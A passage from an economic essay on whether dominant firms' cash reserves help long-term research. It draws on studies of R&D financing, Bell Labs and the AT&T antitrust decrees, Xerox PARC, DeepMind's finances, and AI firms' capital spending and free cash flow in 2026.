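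Suppose the ten-year programme would pay 15. On average it loses 1.3 if q is 0.90 and gains 3.1 if q is 0.98. A reserve that raises q from 0.90 to 0.98 is therefore worth 4.4 to the firm, almost half the full cost of the programme. The reserve only has to cover the years in which other funding falls through.

These probabilities are invented, and the example harshly treats unfinished work as worthless. It also assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on how the research is going. Stopping a programme that has turned out to be hopeless saves money, so a reserve is useful only when the research would otherwise be interrupted for some other reason, such as a recession or a nervous investor.

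### Does a shortage of money hold research back?

The ideal experiment would give some firms extra cash at random and see whether they spent it on research. If they did, they must have had worthwhile projects that they could not fund with outside money. Economists have had to compare firms' R&D with their cash flow instead, which is harder to interpret because a firm whose sales are rising has more cash but may also have better reasons to do research.

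*Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) studied American high-tech firms between 1990 and 2004. After allowing for lasting differences between firms and yearly changes across each industry, it found that young firms' R&D rose and fell with their cash flow and the money they raised from new shares, while neither had much effect on R&D at mature firms. The estimates for young firms are large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in American R&D. Some of the link may still reflect good news about individual firms, which would raise both their share price and their wish to invest.

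Cash reserves helped young firms keep their R&D steadier through the boom and collapse in share issues between 1998 and 2002. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, estimate that these firms used cash to reduce the swings in their R&D by about 75 per cent. Firms with easier access to finance also kept their R&D steady, but seem not to have needed cash reserves to do it.

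Most such studies treat R&D as a single sum, although a shortage of money could affect a ten-year research programme very differently from next year's product. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Research and/or Development?*, used US census data that separate research from development. They compared firms by how much debt they had to refinance during the 2008 financial crisis, when borrowing suddenly became harder. Those with more to refinance cut R&D more. Almost all of the extra cuts fell on basic and applied research, while development, the work closest to market, hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence that secure funding matters for long research in particular.

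The evidence that cash flow affects R&D at large firms is mixed. Hall and Lerner report that R&D at large German manufacturers did not respond to changes in cash flow. At large British ones, cash flow helped to predict whether a firm did any R&D, but not how much. R&D has tended to respond to cash flow more at American firms than at French ones. Hall and Lerner leave open whether this is because American firms find outside money more expensive or simply because they react faster to signs of demand from the stock market.

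A firm that already has enough cash for every project it wants to do will not change how much research it does if its profits rise or fall by a billion dollars. It might behave quite differently if it lost most of its profits, but studies of ordinary changes in cash flow cannot show whether it would, so they do not establish that a giant's profits are irrelevant to its research. Google and Microsoft resemble the mature firms in these studies. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the young firms because they depend on investors, although they raise far larger sums.

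### What investors can do instead

Shapiro doubts Schumpeter's financing argument because modern capital markets can also pay for research, and good evidence from the 1990s supports him. In *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, Brown and Petersen (2007) studied companies that had recently joined the stock market. By 2000, these newcomers made close to half of all sales and did more than half of the R&D in five important high-tech industries. They had paid for much of this R&D by selling shares, and some quickly displaced leading incumbents.

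Venture capital addresses some of the same obstacles at an earlier stage. Venture capitalists examine a young company closely before they invest, often join its board, and hand over the money in stages. Hall and Lerner consider staging the investors' strongest control, because it gives them regular chances to stop funding the company. Venture capitalists give early-stage companies less money per round, and wait longer between rounds when a company has more physical assets.

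In the worked example, investors deliberately lower q by funding the research in stages. This makes sense if they can tell at each stage whether the research is going well. If they can't, a programme may end because its progress is hard to show. The funds are also poorly suited to a fifteen-year research programme, because they usually last about ten years, after which their investors expect their money back.

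The supply of venture capital is also unsteady. The annual flow into American funds rose tenfold in the early 1980s and then fell steadily from 1987 to 1991. A similar rise and fall followed between 1996 and 2003. Hall and Lerner cite an estimate that doubling the inflow raises the price of venture deals by 7 to 21 per cent, while companies funded in booms succeed about as often as those funded in lean years. A startup's survival can therefore depend on when it needs its next funding round. Capital markets have made it much easier for a newcomer to begin a research programme, but a firm with its own cash reserve is still better placed to continue one through a bad market.

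### Cash as a weapon against rivals

American firms have greatly increased their cash holdings since the early 1980s. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash Than They Used To?*, attribute the rise in the average ratio of cash to assets mainly to caution. Firms' cash flows had become riskier, and the typical firm spent more on R&D. It also had less inventory and less money due from customers, which it could have turned into cash in an emergency. The rise was concentrated among firms that paid no dividends, and the large cash holdings of a few big companies did not cause it.

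A cash reserve may also discourage competitors from pursuing the same innovation. In *Cash Holdings, Competition, and Innovation*, Lyandres and Palazzo (2016) modeled firms that use cash to commit themselves to innovating. In the model, a firm that clearly has the money to develop a new product is more likely to do so, and a competitor that expects this has less reason to try to develop it too. In American data from 1977 to 2006, innovative firms did hold less cash when their rivals held more, particularly where they expected strong competition.

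In *Product Market Threats and the Value of Corporate Cash Holdings*, Chi and Su examine the same rivalry from the weaker firm's side. In their model, a financially strong firm can use predatory tactics to make a weak one invest too little, so the weak firm benefits from having cash ready when an opportunity appears. They found that investors value cash more in firms that face more of this threat. A rich rival may therefore make a cash reserve more useful for survival but the race itself less attractive.

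Successful firms accumulate cash, so it is difficult to show that cash causes success. Fresard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, addressed this problem in two ways. One used the share of physical assets in a firm's balance sheet, which is related to how much cash the firm holds but should not affect its sales directly. Across 105 product markets, a firm whose cash relative to its rivals' was one standard deviation higher gained 2.9 per cent in market share over the next two years.

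The other method used large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed firms to new foreign competition. Firms had to respond with the cash they already held, and those with more cash did better. The tariff evidence is more convincing, since firms with few physical assets may grow at a different rate for many reasons. The advantage of holding more cash was greater when rivals were financially weak. However, Fresard measured market share, which a firm can gain through advertising or low prices as well as research.

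These strategic effects may not apply to companies that can raise money whenever they like. *Cash Holdings and Competition*, a study of listed American firms from 1980 to 2007, found that competition led financially constrained firms to hold more cash and to issue shares more often and in larger amounts. It found no systematic relation for unconstrained firms. A giant firm's large reserve could still discourage a startup, even if that is not why the firm holds it.

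### When spare cash goes to waste

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that a rich firm's managers were likely to waste its spare cash. He defined "free cash flow" more strictly than usual, as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. By that definition, shareholders should get all of it. Jensen argued that managers often keep it because running a bigger firm brings them more power and higher pay, and because growth creates positions they can promote people into.

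Managers with plenty of cash can avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising money from investors. Jensen objected to this independence, which also makes a cash reserve valuable for long research. He expected the most waste in businesses that earn large rents, because competition there penalizes inefficiency less. If he was right, a moat provides money for research but also weakens the pressure to spend it well.

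Continuing hopeless programmes can cost a firm as much as it gains from secure funding. Suppose the ten-year programme described earlier has a payoff of 15 and no risk of interruption, but half of all such programmes prove hopeless after three years. A firm that stops the hopeless ones spends an average of 6.5 per programme to earn an average of 7.5, while a firm that finishes every programme spends 10 to earn the same amount.

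Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for the 200 firms in a business survey. By then the industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink, but its managers kept exploring. Estimates of the value of the reserves produced by each dollar of exploration and development spending ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. The managers also bought companies in businesses they knew little about. Exxon acquired an office equipment maker, and Mobil acquired a retailer.

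Oil exploration is quite unlike long research, and Jensen cited evidence that investors saw a difference. Share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, but they tended to rise when firms announced increases in R&D. Investors evidently did not see research as a typical way to waste money, though the price changes reflect only their expectations, which may have been too optimistic.

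Jensen's remedy was for a company to borrow money and hand it to shareholders, so that it would have to use its future cash to pay interest. For a research firm, this debt could bring back the interruptions that a reserve prevents. Hall and Lerner note that the debt-financed takeovers of the 1980s happened almost entirely in industries where R&D was unimportant, and that heavily indebted research firms suffered more than others when they got into difficulties. A later study of 495 such takeovers found that patenting did not fall and that other inventors cited the firms' patents more often afterwards. The buyers may have chosen companies whose research could withstand the debt.

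*The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) describes Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and shareholders as still "the cornerstone of modern corporate finance". *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), which reassesses his 1986 argument, notes that firms mature enough to distribute cash to shareholders dominate the American stock market by value and earnings. His argument therefore concerns most very large companies, whereas the findings about cash shortages concern mainly young ones.

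It is still unclear how Jensen's argument applies to the giants that build AI. Jensen thought debt did most good in firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and mattered less for fast-growing firms that regularly had to raise money from investors. The giants have both large cash flows and what they believe are excellent prospects. Whether their cash is "free" in Jensen's sense depends on whether their AI projects will be worth the cost, and their investors disagree about that.

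### How much slack is useful

Management researchers have studied a broader version of the same question. They use "slack" for any resources beyond the minimum that an organisation needs for its present output, including spare staff and equipment as well as money. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) argued that innovation should rise with slack up to a point and then fall, because slack lets people experiment with uncertain projects but also weakens the discipline over which projects continue. They found this pattern in data on 264 departments of two multinational companies.

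The data came from surveys of two companies, which are a narrow basis for a general rule. Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the test with the accounts of a large sample of listed American firms from 1993 to 2011. They found a similar relationship between financial slack and R&D, including during economic downturns. But they measured R&D spending, and a firm with too much slack might well keep funding projects that a poorer firm would have stopped. R&D spending could also fall at high levels of slack because some firms are mature and have accumulated cash for lack of new projects.

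## What the research laboratories of dominant firms produced

R&D budgets show how much a rich firm spends on research, but not what it discovers or who profits. People who believe that dominance helps innovation usually point to a few famous laboratories, above all Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. If they are right, these laboratories should provide the strongest evidence.

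### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

The Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), ran most of the US telephone network for much of the twentieth century. In 1956 it controlled 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its operating companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research from Bell Labs.

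When AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branches of science would help with electrical communication, so the company supported many of them. It assumed that discoveries would eventually be useful somewhere in such a large business. By 1950 Bell Labs employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and Claude Shannon developed information theory there. Watzinger and Schnitzer count nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing, for work done at Bell Labs (*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, 2022).

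AT&T did not pay for this research as an ordinary monopolist would. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. In simplified form, the revenue they allowed was

R = C + sK

where C is the company's yearly costs, K is the capital it has invested and s is the return that regulators consider fair. If they accept research as a cost, another $10 million of research raises both C and R by $10 million, and telephone customers pay for it. An unregulated monopolist would have to take the $10 million out of its profits. But it would also keep the savings if the research cut its costs, whereas a regulated firm has to pass them on when regulators next review its prices. Regulation thus made research cheap for AT&T but also reduced the reward for success.

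Bell Labs had unusually steady funding as a result. The Bell System spent 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue on R&D from 1966 to 1982, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. With funding this steady, the ten-year programme in the earlier example would have had a nearly 100 per cent chance of keeping its funding each year. An unregulated company can offer researchers that much security only while its moat lasts.

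AT&T did not always use what its researchers found. In 1934 a federal investigation reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them. In the same year, a Bell Labs engineer named Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. A company with competitors would have risked one of them selling the machine first.

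### The 1956 decree and the spread of Bell's inventions

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement, which required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

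Only about 42 per cent of these patents were most likely to be used in telephone and telegraph equipment. The rest were mainly useful in industries where AT&T did not compete, so economists can compare the effect of free licences in a market that AT&T controlled with their effect elsewhere.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' new patents cited the Bell patents, to gauge how much those companies were building on Bell's inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Both groups gained citations at the same pace until 1954, when AT&T first proposed the licensing terms. From 1955 to 1960 each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the expected 0.115.

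Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase in citations. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, while larger and older companies' citations rose by only 6 per cent. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other large companies already had licensing arrangements with AT&T and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations did not rise, which makes it less likely that the overall increase happened only because Bell's fields had become more fashionable.

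All the gains came from outside telecommunications. Companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the Bell operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones to the network. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase in innovation only in other markets. One of these was semiconductors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, considered the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important events in that industry's history because it led AT&T to license the transistor freely.

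AT&T itself hardly cut back on innovation after the decree. Its new patents cited its older ones a little less often, but the fall was less than a third of the increase in citations from other companies. Its researchers shifted towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. "How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation" suggests that regulation explains why the response was so small. AT&T could also still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued after the decree.

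The decree therefore shows that a monopolist's unused or closely guarded inventions can be worth a good deal to others. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if an unregulated company expected to give away its future inventions, because such a company would have no telephone subscribers to cover its research costs.

### What changed when the Bell System broke up

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the firm agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. From 1984 seven independent regional companies ran the local networks. They had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could buy equipment from anyone. The Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 per cent in 1986.

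To measure the break-up's effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer identified 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. They compared patenting there with patenting in 6,144 similar fields where Bell had been less active. Patenting followed the same trend in both sets until the break-up was announced. From 1982 to 1990, patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields was 19 per cent higher than expected from the comparison fields (95 per cent interval, 7 to 31 per cent), or 1,065 extra patents a year.

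Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase in patents. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63 per cent of it, which suggests that many capable competitors had been waiting for a chance to sell. The new patents also covered a wider range of technologies and cited Bell's work less often.

More competition can lead companies to patent inventions they would otherwise have kept secret, so a rise in patents might not mean a rise in research. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore also looked at R&D spending. R&D spending at telecommunications companies outside the Bell System rose from about 4 per cent of sales to about 6 per cent after the announcement, with no similar rise in related industries.

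The effect on Bell is harder to measure because there was only one Bell. The study built a substitute from the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted so that together they matched Bell's record before 1982. Compared with this substitute, Bell's successor companies filed 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24 per cent from Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year, an increase of 37 per cent. This second estimate used a different mix of companies, with General Motors and DuPont among its largest components. Both results depend on how well these mixes represent what Bell would have done without the settlement, and IBM was itself the target of an antitrust suit that the government dropped on the day it announced the Bell settlement.

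The 1956 decree gave competitors access to Bell's technology, but telecommunications patenting rose substantially only after the break-up gave them access to customers. The break-up made the telephone market more contestable, in Shapiro's terms, and this seems to have mattered more to other firms than free use of Bell's patents. Losing its protected customers led Bell to produce fewer but apparently more important inventions.

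Bell Labs was still doing long-term research in 1990, although many observers had feared that the break-up of AT&T would end it. AT&T's R&D budget grew from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about a tenth of the laboratory's budget still went to basic research. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later contributed to four Nobel Prizes. But the study stops in 1990, which is early for judging research that takes decades. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs with its equipment business, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent lost most of its value after the telecommunications boom collapsed, and in 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, pulled out of several areas of basic physics. The critics may have been right that the break-up would harm basic research, even if it did not harm innovation as a whole.

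### Xerox PARC and the customers Xerox already had

Xerox dominated the market for plain-paper copiers in the 1960s thanks to its patents, and it used the profits to open the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. The decision was partly defensive, because its managers worried that computer screens might one day replace paper in offices.

PARC's researchers soon developed much of the technology used in modern offices. Their Alto computer, running in 1973, had a mouse and a screen that could show windows and different typefaces. They connected Altos through Ethernet, a local network they invented, and printed documents on a laser printer. Some of this work built on government-funded research. The mouse came from Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute, and the US defence research agency had funded earlier work by many researchers whom PARC hired.

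Xerox did not sell an office computer based on this work until 1981. The computer, called the Star, cost more than $16,000 per workstation, and customers needed several workstations, a network and a printer to get the full benefit. IBM introduced its personal computer the same year for about a tenth of the price. Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and Apple's Macintosh brought a similar style of computing to a much larger market in 1984. Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of Ethernet, left PARC to start 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to start Adobe.

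Xerox did profit from the laser printer. It began selling a large one in 1977 and built a business worth billions of dollars, which by most accounts repaid the cost of PARC many times over. Laser printing used much of the same technology as copying, and Xerox could sell the machines to its existing customers through its existing sales force. It lacked these complementary assets for personal computers. Even in printing, Xerox concentrated on large, expensive machines, and Hewlett-Packard took the lead in desktop printers.

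Xerox PARC is good evidence that monopoly profits can fund excellent research, including research far from the firm's current products. It also suggests that firms most easily use results that fit what they already sell. In 1975 Xerox settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its copier patents, and Japanese manufacturers soon took a large part of the market. Managers busy defending the copier business had less attention to spare for a new one.

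### Why large companies withdrew from science

Large American companies as a group did less science in the following decades. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that publications by company scientists fell between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. The value attributable to firms' scientific research also fell, while that attributable to their patents held steady. Firms might have published less because they had become more secretive, but Arora and his colleagues doubt that changes in publication practices were the main cause.

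An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, links the decline to globalisation and to firms' narrower range of businesses. The range matters because nobody can predict where a scientific discovery will be useful. If a discovery has an independent 5 per cent chance of being useful in each line of business, a company with n lines has a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of being able to use it in at least one. That is 64 per cent for a company with twenty lines and 19 per cent for one with four. The old Bell System followed the same reasoning, less formally, when it decided to support basic science.

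Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi's *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (2018) offers another explanation, based on the growth of American universities. In this theory, universities first help corporate laboratories by training scientists for them. Later, university research leads to startups, and large firms find it more attractive to rely on the startups' inventions than to do the research themselves.

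This division of labour can work very well. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) gives the example of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic science, startups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed key parts of the technology, and Pfizer tested, produced and distributed BioNTech's vaccine.

Other discoveries may be made in universities but never taken up by companies. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents now cite novel science less often, and that this decline tends to occur where large companies publish less of their own science, especially in the physical sciences. The correlation does not establish that the drop in publishing caused the drop in citations, because firms might have left fields where they no longer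 saw anything to use.

Published research also helps competitors. In a study of 800,000 company publications, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that firms do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. A large cash reserve does not solve this appropriability problem. American companies built up more cash in the decades when corporate science declined, though these were not necessarily the companies whose research declined. If a lack of money had been the main obstacle, one would have expected more science.

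### Google's money and DeepMind's losses

Google went against this trend. Google Brain, a research group it started in 2011, worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, and published much of its work. In 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London startup, for around £400 million, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. Until then, venture capitalists, including Thiel's firm, had funded DeepMind.

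Google did not publish a separate budget for Brain, but British companies have to file accounts, so DeepMind's finances are public. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* and Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* give these figures:

| Year | DeepMind's revenue | DeepMind's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million |
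| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million |

DeepMind spent about £400 million on staff in 2018, which was most of its costs. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that by the end of that year the company owed £1.04 billion, including £883 million to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2019 Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion. An outside lender would be unlikely to lend so much to a laboratory with few assets beyond its researchers' knowledge, or to forgive the debt so easily.

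DeepMind's losses were small for Alphabet, which made a net profit of about $34 billion in 2019, mostly from advertising. DeepMind's loss that year was less than 2 per cent of that profit. A startup with the same losses would have needed new investors nearly every year.

DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, about £44 million on revenue of £826 million. Its accounts for 2023 describe its business as providing research services to other companies in the Alphabet group, so its revenue depends largely on what those companies agree to pay. Its early losses and later profits therefore don't measure the value of its research.

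### How much of the value Google kept

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016, years earlier than most experts had expected. The program was not a product and earned almost nothing directly. It probably helped DeepMind recruit researchers, and the company reused some of the methods, but it also showed competitors what was possible.

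AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was useful to far more people. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and in 2020 AlphaFold reached an accuracy close to that of laboratory experiments for many proteins. DeepMind published the method, and by July 2022 it had released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Researchers around the world received most of the benefit, but Alphabet also set up a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to earn money from this line of research. Its first two partnerships with drug makers, in January 2024, brought in $82.5 million up front. This is small next to DeepMind's losses, though drugs take many years to develop.

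AlphaFold was only partly a private achievement. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over several decades, mostly with public money, and deposited in an open database. Alphabet's profits paid for only the last few years of the research that led to AlphaFold.

Google kept much more of the value of its own chips. In 2013 its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed a chip for neural networks and was using it by 2015. On Google's own tasks, the first version was 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard processors of the time. Google could profit from the chips without selling them, because they lowered the cost of services it already ran for billions of users. In Shapiro's equation, this gain is the term X₀ΔM, the extra margin on existing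 sales. DeepMind's work to reduce electricity use in Google's data centres was valuable for the same reason.

The Transformer, a design for neural networks, had the largest effect on the industry. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017, and nearly all leading language models since then have used it or a close variant. Google used it to improve translation and search, but OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released a chatbot before Google did. All eight researchers had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies.

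Nobody can reliably estimate how much Google gained from its research. DeepMind's purchase price and its losses from 2017 to 2019 came to about £1.65 billion, and cheaper computing and better search could plausibly have repaid that several times over. The research also gave Google the people and experience to become a frontier developer. Even so, Google seems to have captured more value from inventions that improved services it already sold than from those that made new products possible. Xerox similarly gained more from the laser printer than from the personal computer.

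### Long research without a monopoly

Much of the longest-running research behind modern AI took place outside dominant firms. Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal kept working on neural networks, with Canadian public funding, through years when most of their field had lost interest. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their small company the following year, more than 25 years after Hinton's best-known early paper on training such networks.

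Yann LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988, four years after the company's break-up, and developed neural networks that read handwritten digits. Banks later used the technology to process cheques. AT&T still had a large long-distance business at the time, but it no longer had a protected local monopoly.

OpenAI, a more recent case, began in December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, of which it received roughly $130 million. It used that money to hire researchers away from richer companies and produce its first two GPT models. Donations could not pay for much larger models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers.

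OpenAI's history supports part of Schumpeter's argument. OpenAI started an ambitious research programme without monopoly profits, but turned to Microsoft, a dominant firm, when the programme became expensive. Under a contract between them, Microsoft paid for the research and OpenAI, which had more to gain from changing the market, carried it out. Universities and public agencies can support work for decades without expecting to own the results, but they could not easily have paid for a large data centre or the hundreds of engineers needed to run it.

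### Dominant firms without famous laboratories

People remember Bell Labs and PARC for their inventions. Dominant firms that did little research, or did it badly, leave no comparable record, so judging only by famous laboratories makes dominance look better for research than it is.

Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining around 1900. One of its chemists, William Burton, found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of crude by heating the heavier oil under pressure. Around 1910 he asked for $1 million to build a plant. Standard Oil could easily have afforded it, but the head office in New York refused, partly because the process seemed dangerous. After a court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Burton's division became an independent company in Indiana, which approved the plant and had the process running in 1913. Other refiners soon paid to use it.

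Watzinger and Schnitzer also applied their method to the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9 per cent relative to similar fields (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 24.6 per cent). But the motor car was rapidly increasing demand for petrol, which would have encouraged oil research in any case. The comparison with similar technologies may not remove that effect entirely.

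US Steel made about two thirds of the country's steel when J. P. Morgan formed it in 1901, but it opened a central research laboratory only in the late 1920s. An Austrian company began making steel with a faster, cheaper oxygen process in 1952, and a small American producer, McLouth, adopted it in 1954. US Steel, still the largest producer in the country, followed about a decade after McLouth. It had many working older furnaces, and economists have argued ever since about whether it was a mistake to wait or sensible to keep using plant it had already paid for.

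These two firms are also hand-picked, for the opposite reason. A fair test would start from a list of firms that once dominated their markets, then record how much research each did and what it produced. The work by Arora and colleagues on corporate science comes closer to that than any collection of famous laboratories, because it covers large companies across many industries. Large companies are not always dominant, but their scientists were publishing less, which suggests that size and wealth are not enough to sustain science.

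## How AI development was financed in 2026

In 2019 Alphabet could cover DeepMind's loss with less than 2 per cent of its profit. In the third quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure, mostly for AI, exceeded the cash from all its businesses. The same was true of Amazon and Meta. Of the four large technology firms that fund AI from older businesses, only Microsoft still covered its investment from its operations.

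### The giants' cash flow in the third quarter

| July to September 2026, billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | 121% | −9.1 |
| Amazon | about 42 | 75.9 | about 180% | −33.5 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | – | 45.2 | – | 18.6 |

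Alphabet's figures come from its earnings release, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Meta's figures come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), except for operating cash flow, which comes from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Free cash flow for Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft's capital expenditure, come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Amazon's capital expenditure comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and its operating cash flow is calculated from its free cash flow and capital expenditure.

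These figures are all quarterly, whereas the $42.4 billion outflow in Amazon's own release (2026) covers twelve months. The companies also define free cash flow slightly differently. Amazon deducts incentives and the proceeds of asset sales from its capital expenditure, while Meta adds repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes assets it acquires through such leases and pays for later, so adding it to free cash flow would overstate operating cash flow. Only Meta's free cash flow is close enough to zero for the definition to matter much.

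Together the four companies had negative free cash flow of about $26 billion in the quarter. Their total over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion, but down from $209 billion a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They now plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach $1 trillion in 2027.

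Amazon's deficit came from rising capital expenditure rather than a weak business. Its operating margin of 13.9 per cent was its highest ever, and its operating cash flow over twelve months rose by 29 per cent to $168 billion. Capital expenditure grew much faster, and Amazon expects it to reach $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

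Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had planned because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Its free cash flow would probably have been positive even without the delay. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial gap between Microsoft and rivals that have had to rely more on capital markets.

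A company with negative free cash flow can draw on its reserves, but it may have borrowed those reserves. Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $0.8 billion in the second, which was less than it paid in dividends that quarter (Meta, 2026). Yet its cash and securities grew from $81.2 billion at the end of March to $90.3 billion at the end of June, so most of the increase presumably came from borrowing. By then it had $83.7 billion of long-term debt, and its cash and securities exceeded that debt by less than $7 billion (Meta, 2026).

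Meta's plans for the full year imply capital expenditure of $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operating cash flow stayed at $33 billion, it would need $16 billion to $26 billion from reserves or investors. At that rate, its June reserve would last roughly a year, although the fourth quarter is usually its strongest for advertising.

Some of Meta's expansion does not appear in its capital expenditure. It is providing 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and has agreed to lease them from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are providing the other $33 billion, which Meta will repay through rent.

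### How Alphabet made a profit and ran short of cash

Alphabet's accounts show how a company can earn $26 billion in three months and still need outside money.

| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | +8.4 |
| Pay in the form of shares | +8.6 |
| Losses on securities | +9.0 |
| Other adjustments | +7.2 |
| Changes in working capital | −17.4 |
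| **Operating cash flow** | **42.3** |
| Capital expenditure | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |

Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment during the quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. It will deduct most of the cost of the new assets in later years, so depreciation will reduce its profit by more as the data centres start operating, even if it stops building new ones.

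Working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business, was the other large use of cash. Alphabet has started selling complete systems built around TPUs, the AI chips it designs, and has to pay for them before customers do. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. It also paid a European Union fine of about $5.2 billion. Without the fine and the $3.2 billion it added to inventory that quarter, its free cash flow would have been close to zero.

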